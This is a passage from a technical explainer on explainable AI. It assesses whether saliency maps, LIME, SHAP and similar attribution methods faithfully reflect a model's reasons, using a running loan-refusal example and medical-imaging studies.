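| 2 | an interactive visualisation or simulation | a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | a function that answers "why did you just do that?" | a log in a standard format that also records high-level decisions |
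| 4 | a function that answers "what would you do if …?" | a log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | not defined in the draft | tools for visualising the log |

None of these levels explicitly requires the answers or the logged reasons to be true. To decide whether a system meets a level, an assessor checks whether the property is "demonstrably present". The postcode lender's software would have this property even if it answered every "why" question with "your income is low".

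The definition of transparency is more demanding, because it requires the information that a system or its designers pass on to be "honest" and relevant to the causes of a decision. Winfield and colleagues take this to rule out false or deceptive information. On that reading, the income letter fails at every level, which makes 7001 stricter about truth than TS 6254. But "honest" usually describes a speaker's intentions, so a lender that sincerely trusts a faulty explanation tool can be honest while giving a false explanation. More importantly, no level includes a method for the assessor to check whether an explanation is true.

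The drafters debated whether a system should provide a plain log or an explanation, because an explanation adds the system's own interpretation and could introduce bias or error. For investigators, level 4 requires access to the internal processes of the robot's control system. A reason that the software records as it acts on a rule is good evidence. A neural network, however, has no ready-made reason to record, so a developer might log the output of a post-hoc tool instead.

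User level 4 is easier to test. An applicant could ask what the lender would do if her income were 48,000 dollars, and an assessor could submit an application with that income to check the answer. At the postcode lender, this would expose an explanation tool that relied on income. Level 4 requires the system to answer such questions, but does not require anyone to check the answers.

The minimum for compliance is also low, since a system only has to reach level 1 for a single group. In principle, a lender could comply by giving users a manual. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement that a system complies "misleading" and want assessors to report the level for each group along with the evidence.

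An appendix to IEEE 7001 assesses a medical diagnosis system whose users, the clinicians, need an interactive account of how it works and answers to "why" and "what if" questions. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) objects that the assessment does not address how anyone can know that an explanation matches the actual reason. The paper's own scoresheet covers this in an entry called "veracity", which records whether explanations are of high or low reliability and what the developers have done to ensure it.

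They tried the scoresheet on ChatGPT, asking it to recommend activities in a city and explain its choices. It did well on the range of questions it could answer, but they found no information on whether its explanations reflected its actual reasons. A chatbot like this appears to have the functions user levels 3 and 4 require. In 2021 the drafters considered those levels beyond the state of the art in robotics, so they may have expected building those functions to be the hard part.

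Winikoff and colleagues also suggest an experiment. The tester looks for two cases that the system treats differently, where the explanation for one cites only features that both share. At the postcode lender, the tester could invent two applicants with the same low income, one in the north and one in the south. The lender approves the northerner and refuses the southerner, so "low income" cannot be a sufficient reason for the refusal. It could still be part of the reason, so the tester would have to vary income as well. If the lender refuses southerners and approves northerners at every income, income makes no difference to its decisions.

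## What saliency maps show about a model

A tester can change the postcode or income on a loan application and see whether the decision changes, because the application has only a few features. A chest X-ray has thousands or millions of pixels, and none of them means much alone. Developers of image models therefore usually offer an attribution, a list of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A saliency map is an attribution drawn over the picture as a heat map. A doctor who sees a shadow on the lung highlighted will probably conclude that the model based its diagnosis on the shadow. Whether she is right depends partly on how the software computed the scores.

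### The gradient

The simplest map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. A network that classifies images computes a score S for each class, such as "pneumonia". If S were a linear formula, its weights would show how much each pixel mattered. A neural network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear formula approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

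The vector w is the gradient of the score. For each pixel and colour channel, it gives the rate at which the score would change if that value alone changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute values, keep the largest one across the colour channels for each pixel, and plot the result. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network.

Because the gradient describes only small changes, it can miss what produced the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

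f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Suppose f is a lender's score and x is income in units of 25,000 dollars. An applicant who earns 50,000 dollars has x = 2 and scores 1. The gradient there is 0, so a gradient map would mark her income as irrelevant, although with no income she would have scored 0. The gradient correctly shows that a slightly different income would not have changed her score, but it does not show that she got the score because of her income.

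### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x and accumulates the gradients on the way. The score for feature i is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

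For the applicant with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, so the method attributes the whole rise to income. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the change in output between the baseline and the input, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to approximately this change.

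The score of 1 is correct for the two incomes being compared. With a baseline of x = 1, an income of 25,000 dollars, the gradient is 0 along the whole path, so the score is 0. This is also correct, because f(2) and f(1) are equal. When a model has several features, changing the baseline can make a feature that counted in an applicant's favour appear as a reason for refusal. The table shows the method applied to the logistic regression from the refused-loan case, for the applicant with an income of 20,000 dollars, one missed payment and a debt of 10,000 dollars, who scored −1.4.

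| Feature | Baseline: zero for everything | Baseline: income of 60,000 dollars, no debt, no missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| income | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| missed payments | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| debt | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| total change in score | −0.2 | −3.2 |

The applicant's income counts in her favour when the baseline is an empty form, but it is the main reason for her refusal when the baseline is a well-paid applicant. A lender could truthfully publish either result, so an attribution is incomplete unless it states its baseline.

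A black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of zero, however the network uses that pixel, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero there. Very dark pixels usually score little. A collapsed lung appears on an X-ray partly as a dark area, so this baseline can hide the evidence for it.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that the way pixels are stored can change a saliency map even when the model's predictions stay the same. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They made a copy for the same digits stored as −1 to 0, and adjusted the constants in its first layer so that every prediction stayed the same. The plain gradient also stayed the same, but integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave a different map because zero now represented white. Using the darkest value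 in the data as the baseline fixed this, but the maps differed again when they added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the network to match.

Phillips and colleagues misreport this result in the NIST survey of attacks on explanations, where they write that a small change to the input can greatly change both the output and the map. The output never changed, which is why the result is evidence against the maps. It is weaker evidence against integrated gradients than it may seem, because the formula uses only the difference between the input and the baseline, so adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would restore the original map. But a developer who picks the baseline after seeing the results has considerable freedom over what the explanation shows.

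Mathematical proofs still leave researchers free to choose how to compute a saliency map. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only theirs always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs take the class of methods, the path and the baseline as given.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, which they consider a virtue. Integrated gradients, like LIME, therefore cannot distinguish the counter from the tie-breaker. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not address the logic a network uses or the interactions between features.

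### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, uses values from inside the network. It was designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, layer after layer. The last convolutional layer produces a set of grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. The software computes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of every grid, then averages those gradients within each grid k to get one weight, αₖ. Finally it adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

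map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of grid k at row i and column j. Suppose one grid responds to fur and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", and another responds to wheels and has a weight of −1. A cell where the first grid's value is 3 and the second's is 2 totals −0.5. The map shows nothing there, so it hides evidence against the class. The map is also coarse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 by 14 cells, stretched over the whole image.

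Some networks average each of these grids and compute the class score directly from the averages. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) notes that for these networks the map is an exact rearrangement of the class score. This makes the map faithful to the network's last step. But each cell may draw on a wide area of the image, and most of the computation happens in earlier layers, so heat over the lung does not prove that the network used the lung.

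Selvaraju and colleagues checked their Grad-CAM maps by covering patches of 2,510 images and recording how much the class score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the Grad-CAM scores was 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is weak, though rival methods did worse, which supports their claim that Grad-CAM was the most faithful method available. They also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until a network assigned more than 99.99 percent probability to "airliner". The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the animals. They count this as robustness, but it also means that a map can highlight the right object for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability.

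### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend at all on what a network has learned. They used the same two kinds of check as Elia and colleagues' score. First, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until all the weights were random, and made a new map at each stage. Second, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels. A method passes if its maps change. The table gives the results for randomised weights.

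| Method | What happened to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | it changed substantially | pass |
| Grad-CAM | it changed substantially | pass |
| integrated gradients | it looked much the same, but the signs of the scores changed | mixed |
| guided backpropagation, a gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network | it hardly changed | fail |
| guided Grad-CAM, the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM | it hardly changed | fail |

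After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map. The rank correlation with the original scores, signs included, nevertheless fell to zero almost at once. Many heat maps show only the size of each score, so a viewer would miss this change. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights.

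A saliency map that does not depend on the model's weights can still look right because it follows the edges in the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model, and found that some were strikingly similar. The strongest edge in a photograph of a bird is usually the bird's outline, so a map of edges highlights the bird, and a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird takes this as confirmation.

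"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also shows how edges get into a map. In a network with one layer of small filters, a pixel's gradient depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even random filters produce a map with visible edges. Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is the image itself, so the image's own features appear in the map.

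### What the randomisation test can show

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some sanity-check failures come from the choice of images. For example, if an image shows a handwritten digit on an empty background, a trained network and a random one might both yield a map of the digit, and that map would be correct for the trained network.

They therefore built tasks in which a correct map must differ between a trained network and a random one. In one task, each input paired two photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one. The method also passed their other tasks. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad.

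This shows that guided backpropagation's maps depend at least partly on the model, but it does not show that they would do so on a hospital's scans. Chest X-rays are more like the digits than the pairs of photographs, because the lungs appear in roughly the same place in every image.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Researchers usually measure the change with a similarity score, so random noise does very well because it differs from one map to the next. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower layers' responses unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the upper layers cannot use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer,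 so randomising that layer may barely change their class scores, in which case a faithful map should barely change either.

Guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted patches and measured the effect on the model's output, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They recommend the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check of whether a map responds to the model.

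Failing the randomisation test is still informative if the model's output changed but the saliency map did not. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, randomising the last block of a network changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, yet maps from one method, LeGrad, still correlated with the originals at above 0.93. The study calls passing the test "a weak guarantee". *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* presents a fall in similarity after randomisation as validation that its Grad-CAM heat maps are reliable, but random speckle would also have passed.

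### Recent evidence from medical images

Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a transformer, a newer design, on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both on images from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test for both networks. But on 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point of the map fell inside the area radiologists outlined only 57.5 percent of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1 percent for the transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the area 88.8 percent of the time. Three-dimensional scans can be harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged that 37 of 150 Grad-CAM maps highlighted the right slice of the scan and that none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion.

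A saliency map can be faithful even if it doesn't highlight the region radiologists consider relevant. Suppose a network recognises pneumonia by a tag that one hospital, with many pneumonia patients, prints in the corner of its X-rays. A faithful map would highlight the tag instead of the lung, while a map that traced edges in the image might highlight the lung by chance. Agreement with radiologists measures plausibility, and it is evidence of faithfulness only if the network is known to use the same features as radiologists.

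Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether maps can help a doctor spot a wrong diagnosis. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the site. For each flag, the researchers measured how concentrated the map's heat was on the chest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.484 and 0.524 at separating correct flags from false ones at the original hospital, while the networks' own confidence scored 0.646 and 0.660.

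In Hanoi, concentration did help tell the convolutional network's correct flags from its wrong ones, at 0.618, but confidence did better, at 0.685. The relationship was slightly reversed at the original hospital, so an error detector tuned there performed worse in Hanoi when it included the maps. Adding the maps to confidence did not improve detection by more than 0.011 at any site. The measure is crude, since it counts heat on the wrong lung as heat on the chest, and a finer one might do better. Still, a doctor has little reason to trust a flag because the map's heat is in a sensible place.

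The reliability of saliency maps also depends on the type of model. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested maps from medical vision-language models, which take images and text together, in three ways: whether the highlighted areas overlapped findings more than they overlapped control boxes placed elsewhere, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering them changed the output. Every vision-language model it tested failed at least one test, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. A hospital that replaces its classifier with a vision-language model therefore cannot rely on evaluations of the classifier's maps.

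Even for a single network, a saliency map's appearance is a poor guide to its faithfulness. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, applied seven methods to a network that classifies breast MRI scans. In malignant cases, most of the methods designed to explain a particular class highlighted the lesion, but their scores differed widely on tests that removed the highlighted patches and measured the network's confidence. Two methods with similar scores produced noticeably different maps of scans without lesions. The network was right only 57 percent of the time, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to more accurate networks. The ranking also depended on how the researchers removed the patches, which is a problem for any standard that relies on such tests.

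### When a map is a rationale

In TS 6254's terms, a saliency map that highlights a real tumour is a good justification for the output "malignant", but a rationale only if the tumour affected the network's decision on that scan. An edge detector could provide the same justification without access to the network.

To support a rationale, a tester has to edit the scan it explains and see how the model's score changes. If she replaces the hot area with realistic healthy tissue, the score for "malignant" should fall. If she replaces an equally large cool area instead, the score should stay about the same, since a map that scores every pixel also implies that the cool ones mattered little. The second edit helps check whether the score fell merely because the edited image was unlike anything in the training data, a possibility Sundararajan and colleagues raise. If the scan shows two tumours and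 either would be enough for a high score, she has to replace both. Passing the randomisation test is not a substitute for these edits, because it shows that a method responds to the model, while a rationale concerns one decision.

Even a saliency map that passes testing shows only where the cause is. Highlighting over the heart could mean that the network responded to the heart's size, its outline or a pacemaker. TS 6254 treats the value of a factor as a cause, and a location hardly identifies a factor. Someone still has to state what the cause is and test that claim.

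Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses. Its saliency maps highlighted faces and hair, which suggested that it had learned to use gender. It also mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, which was consistent with that reading. Among the training images, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, its test accuracy rose from 82 to 90 percent. They got the idea from the maps, but the evidence came from the mistakes and the retraining, since a network that relied on surgical caps could also have produced maps that highlighted people's heads.

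## Surrogate models, Shapley values and counterfactuals

A model's decision about a loan application is easier to explain than one about an X-ray, because each feature has a name and the applicant can change some of them. Explanation tools for this kind of data usually run altered copies of the application through the model, record the outputs and summarize them as a few reasons. Whether those reasons are true depends largely on which copies the tool uses and what it compares the applicant with.

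### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME explains a single output by fitting a simple surrogate to the model's behaviour around the corresponding input.

1. Describe the input by parts that a person can follow, such as the words in an email or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make altered copies by removing parts at random.
3. Query the model on each copy and record its output.
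4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using at most K parts, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the aim as a minimisation over a set G of simple models:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

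Here f is the model, g is the surrogate, z is an altered copy of x, and z′ is the same copy described by its parts. L measures how badly g approximates f near x, and Ω penalises g's complexity. D is a distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

LIME should explain the postcode lender's model better than the income surrogate the analyst fitted to old records. LIME's altered copies include high incomes with southern postcodes, a combination that never occurs in the records. The model rejects these copies, so LIME's coefficient for income is close to zero.

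The width σ can change the explanation. In the one-feature model used earlier to illustrate gradients, the score rises from 0 at no income to 1 at 25,000 dollars and then stays flat. Suppose an applicant earns 50,000 dollars, and a version of LIME for numerical data, which shifts values instead of removing them, tries incomes of 0, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 dollars. Only the income of 0 scores below 1.

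| Width σ, in dollars | Weight of incomes 25,000 away | Weight of incomes 50,000 away | Coefficient (rise in score per 25,000 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 0.00 |
| 25,000 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 50,000 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

In LIME's results, income made no difference with a narrow neighbourhood but helped with a wide one. Each result is a fair summary of the model at its own scale, but an applicant who doesn't know the width cannot tell which scale her letter refers to.

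The coefficient also depends on which samples are drawn. If the random draw misses the income of 0, every copy scores 1 and the coefficient is zero at any width. Ribeiro and colleagues call their method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weights, but weights cannot make up for a sample that was never drawn. Drawing more samples can solve this problem. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) added samples until the explanations settled, and used 3,000 per explanation for LIME on tabular data. This deals with the noise, but someone still has to choose the width.

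Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. The parts of the input that the surrogate uses may also be unsuitable for explaining the prediction. For example, hiding patches of a photograph cannot reveal that a model labels pictures "retro" because of their sepia tone. They suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits the altered copies, which is a measure of output fidelity near one input.

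LIME has proved useful for finding possible problems in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The explanation for one post listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. A developer can confirm such a pattern by counting words in the training data, without trusting LIME.

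### Shapley values

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to build SHAP, which treats the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. The score for feature i, out of a set N of n features, is:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

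The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The formula averages the change in expected output from adding feature i over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

Shapley values are easy to compute for the logistic regression from the refused-loan case if the absent features are drawn independently of the known ones. Each feature's contribution to the score is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. If the applicant earns 20,000 dollars and the average is 60,000, income contributes −2.0, the same as under integrated gradients with the average as the baseline. Opaque models take far more work, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, Kernel SHAP, samples subsets and fits a linear model as LIME does, but weights the samples so that the coefficients equal the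 Shapley values. The largest weights go to copies with almost all or almost none of the features present.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have three properties at once. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. These guarantees take the value function v as given, but v depends on how a tool represents not knowing a feature.

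Shapley values have an advantage when an output is overdetermined. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a low income or missed payments, and an applicant has both. Changing one feature at a time would find no cause, because the other would still lead to a refusal. Shapley values, computed relative to an applicant with neither problem, give each feature half the credit for the refusal.

Shapley values also assign half to each problem if the lender refuses only people with both. Under that rule the applicant has to fix only one problem, while under the first rule she has to fix both. The scores correctly divide responsibility for the refusal in either case, but she can't tell from them whether she has to fix one problem or both.

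### Two features that always agree

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example in which the Shapley values depend on how v is defined. A model has two binary features, which are equal in every record and are 1 in half of them. The model uses only the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The task is to explain its output of 1 for the input (1, 1).

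A tool can draw the absent feature's value from all the records, ignoring the known feature (independent sampling), or only from records that match the known feature (conditional sampling).

| Quantity | Independent sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither feature known) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(first known) | 1 | 1 |
| v(second known) | 0.5 | 1 |
| v(both known) | 1 | 1 |
| score of the first feature | ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 | ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25 |
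| score of the second feature | ½ × (0 + 0) = 0 | ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. With conditional sampling, if the second feature is 1, the first must also be 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The second feature therefore gets half the credit, although the model never uses it.

The postcode lender's case is the same, except that its model approves 60 percent of the recorded applicants instead of half. For a refusal, independent sampling assigns −0.6 to postcode and 0 to income, while conditional sampling assigns −0.3 to each. A lender using conditional sampling could truthfully say that, according to SHAP, income was as important as postcode.

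### The dispute over absent features

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling, but because the conditional distributions are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined by the approximation instead. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the world. Finding the effect of one input therefore requires setting it and leaving the others as they would have been, as independent sampling does.

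The argument against independent sampling is that it can produce unrealistic inputs, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year job history, and nobody knows how a network will respond to an applicant unlike any in its training data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested this with an outlier detector. In normal records, all 20 features were close to the same value, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five were close to the opposite value from the rest, so a correct explanation should give those five the highest scores. Independent sampling failed to do this in about a quarter of cases when the data had little noise and in two thirds when they had the most. Conditional sampling failed far less often. The test is hard for independent sampling because mixing features from different records itself creates outliers.

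Frye and colleagues also warn that a developer can build a model so that its explanations hide what it relies on.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between independent and conditional sampling depends on the question. The first is true to the model and the second to the data. A cancer researcher who wants to know which genes affect a drug's success cares little which of several correlated genes one model happened to pick. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional sampling recovered more of the 40 than independent sampling did. They also found a remedy that changes the model instead of the explanation, by training a linear model to spread its weights over correlated genes.

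For lending, they prefer independent sampling. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the company LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster under the independent ranking. That result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the independent score is exactly the change that comes from setting a feature to its average. Their argument does not depend on the experiment, though, because an applicant who wants to know why this lender refused her is asking about the model.

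Conditional sampling can help detect proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from four features, which did not include body mass index. When they added body mass index to the analysis, conditional sampling attributed importance to it because it is correlated with features the model does use. An investigator could use the same method to look for the influence of ethnic origin in a lender's model that excludes it. Chen and colleagues add that a plain correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

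The dispute continues. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), which also works on that version, says the choice is "not a settled matter". Conditional sampling also has a practical weakness. The tool usually has to estimate the conditional distributions from data, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found the results highly sensitive to sparse data. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a third variant, which draws each absent feature separately, as the clearest. Their ratings are evidence of plausibility, and this variant creates even more impossible applicants than ordinary independent sampling.

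For a refusal letter, the case for independent sampling is stronger. With conditional sampling, the postcode lender's letter would list income as a reason, even though the decision process does not use income and so income cannot be a rationale as TS 6254 uses the term. A contract that requires "SHAP values" without specifying the sampling method would let the supplier use either one.

The problem Haga and Vickers raised with correlated features affects both versions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It also finds that switching to conditional SHAP gives no advantage at the point where rankings become unstable. A refusal letter does not need stability, because it concerns a single model.

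### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States. Almost always, 22 of them used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared mostly about whether the top features, their order and their signs matched. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

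Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets, using six measures of agreement. How much the methods disagreed varied a great deal.

- For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.
- For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words in the same position.
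- For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different things. The gradient of the logistic regression's score measures how fast the score changes with each input. For the applicant with an income of 20,000 dollars and one missed payment, it is −0.8 per missed payment and only 0.05 per thousand dollars of income, so missed payments rank first. SHAP compares her with the average applicant. With an average income of 60,000 dollars, it gives income −2.0 and missed payments −0.8 at worst, so income ranks first. Both results are correct for a formula that anyone can read.

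Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements that involved it, and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input in 7 percent of the disagreements that involved that method. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a metric such as fidelity. The sample is small, but the result is worrying because choosing by intuition means choosing the more plausible explanation. A lender could also choose whichever explanation contains the reasons it prefers to give.

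*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. The explanations may also become more faithful if this training makes the model simpler near each input, but agreement alone isn't evidence of that, because two methods can make the same mistake. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a more modest remedy, a ten-item checklist on which researchers state the assumptions behind an attribution, including how they handled absent features. A similar checklist in a standard would at least let auditors see what a score compares.

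### The impossibility theorems

An attribution may not answer its reader's question even when its assumptions are stated. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied what can be inferred from a score about how the output would change if a feature changed. Their results cover every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over some baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

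When a model has only one feature, completeness forces that feature's score to equal the output minus the average output. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant a 60 percent chance of approval, which is also the average. Her income scores 0, although it is the only feature the model uses and a small raise might sharply increase her chance. If an engineer then changes the model only for people with much higher incomes, and the average falls to 30 percent, her income scores 0.3, although the model still gives the same output for her and everyone with a similar income.

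The main theorem generalises this under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. For any rule that uses only the scores to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as "raising income helps" and "raising income hurts", Bilodeau and colleagues prove that:

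specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity here are the rates at which the rule is guaranteed to identify each kind of behaviour correctly, for any model. A rule that guarantees at least 80 percent for one kind can guarantee no more than 20 percent for the other, which is no better than guessing with a weighted coin.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so scores might still work on the networks that people train in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The image tests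 may have been unfairly hard, since they concerned single pixels.

The theorem does not apply in three cases. Most methods describe a linear model correctly. The gradient is enough if the user asks only about a tiny change. And anyone who can query the model can change the feature and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would reveal over 90 percent of the cases in which a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, without false alarms. By their formula, five queries would be enough for a single feature. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so direct testing suits a question about one feature, such as income, better than one about a whole photograph.

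Other researchers have looked for better scores. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which SHAP assigns zero to a feature whose value is enough to determine the prediction, and nonzero scores to features that don't matter. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a corrected, logic-based definition to remove such cases. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the meaning of a zero score still depends on how v is defined. A lender therefore cannot cite a zero score for postcode as proof that its model ignores postcodes.

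A Shapley value is accurate as a comparison with an average over other applicants. People misread it when they take it as advice or as a statement about which features the model uses.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation answers the applicant's question about change directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people about the closest possible world in which the decision would have been different. The tool searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

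d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve

where d is a measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The applicant with an income of 20,000 dollars, one missed payment and a debt of 10,000 dollars has several.

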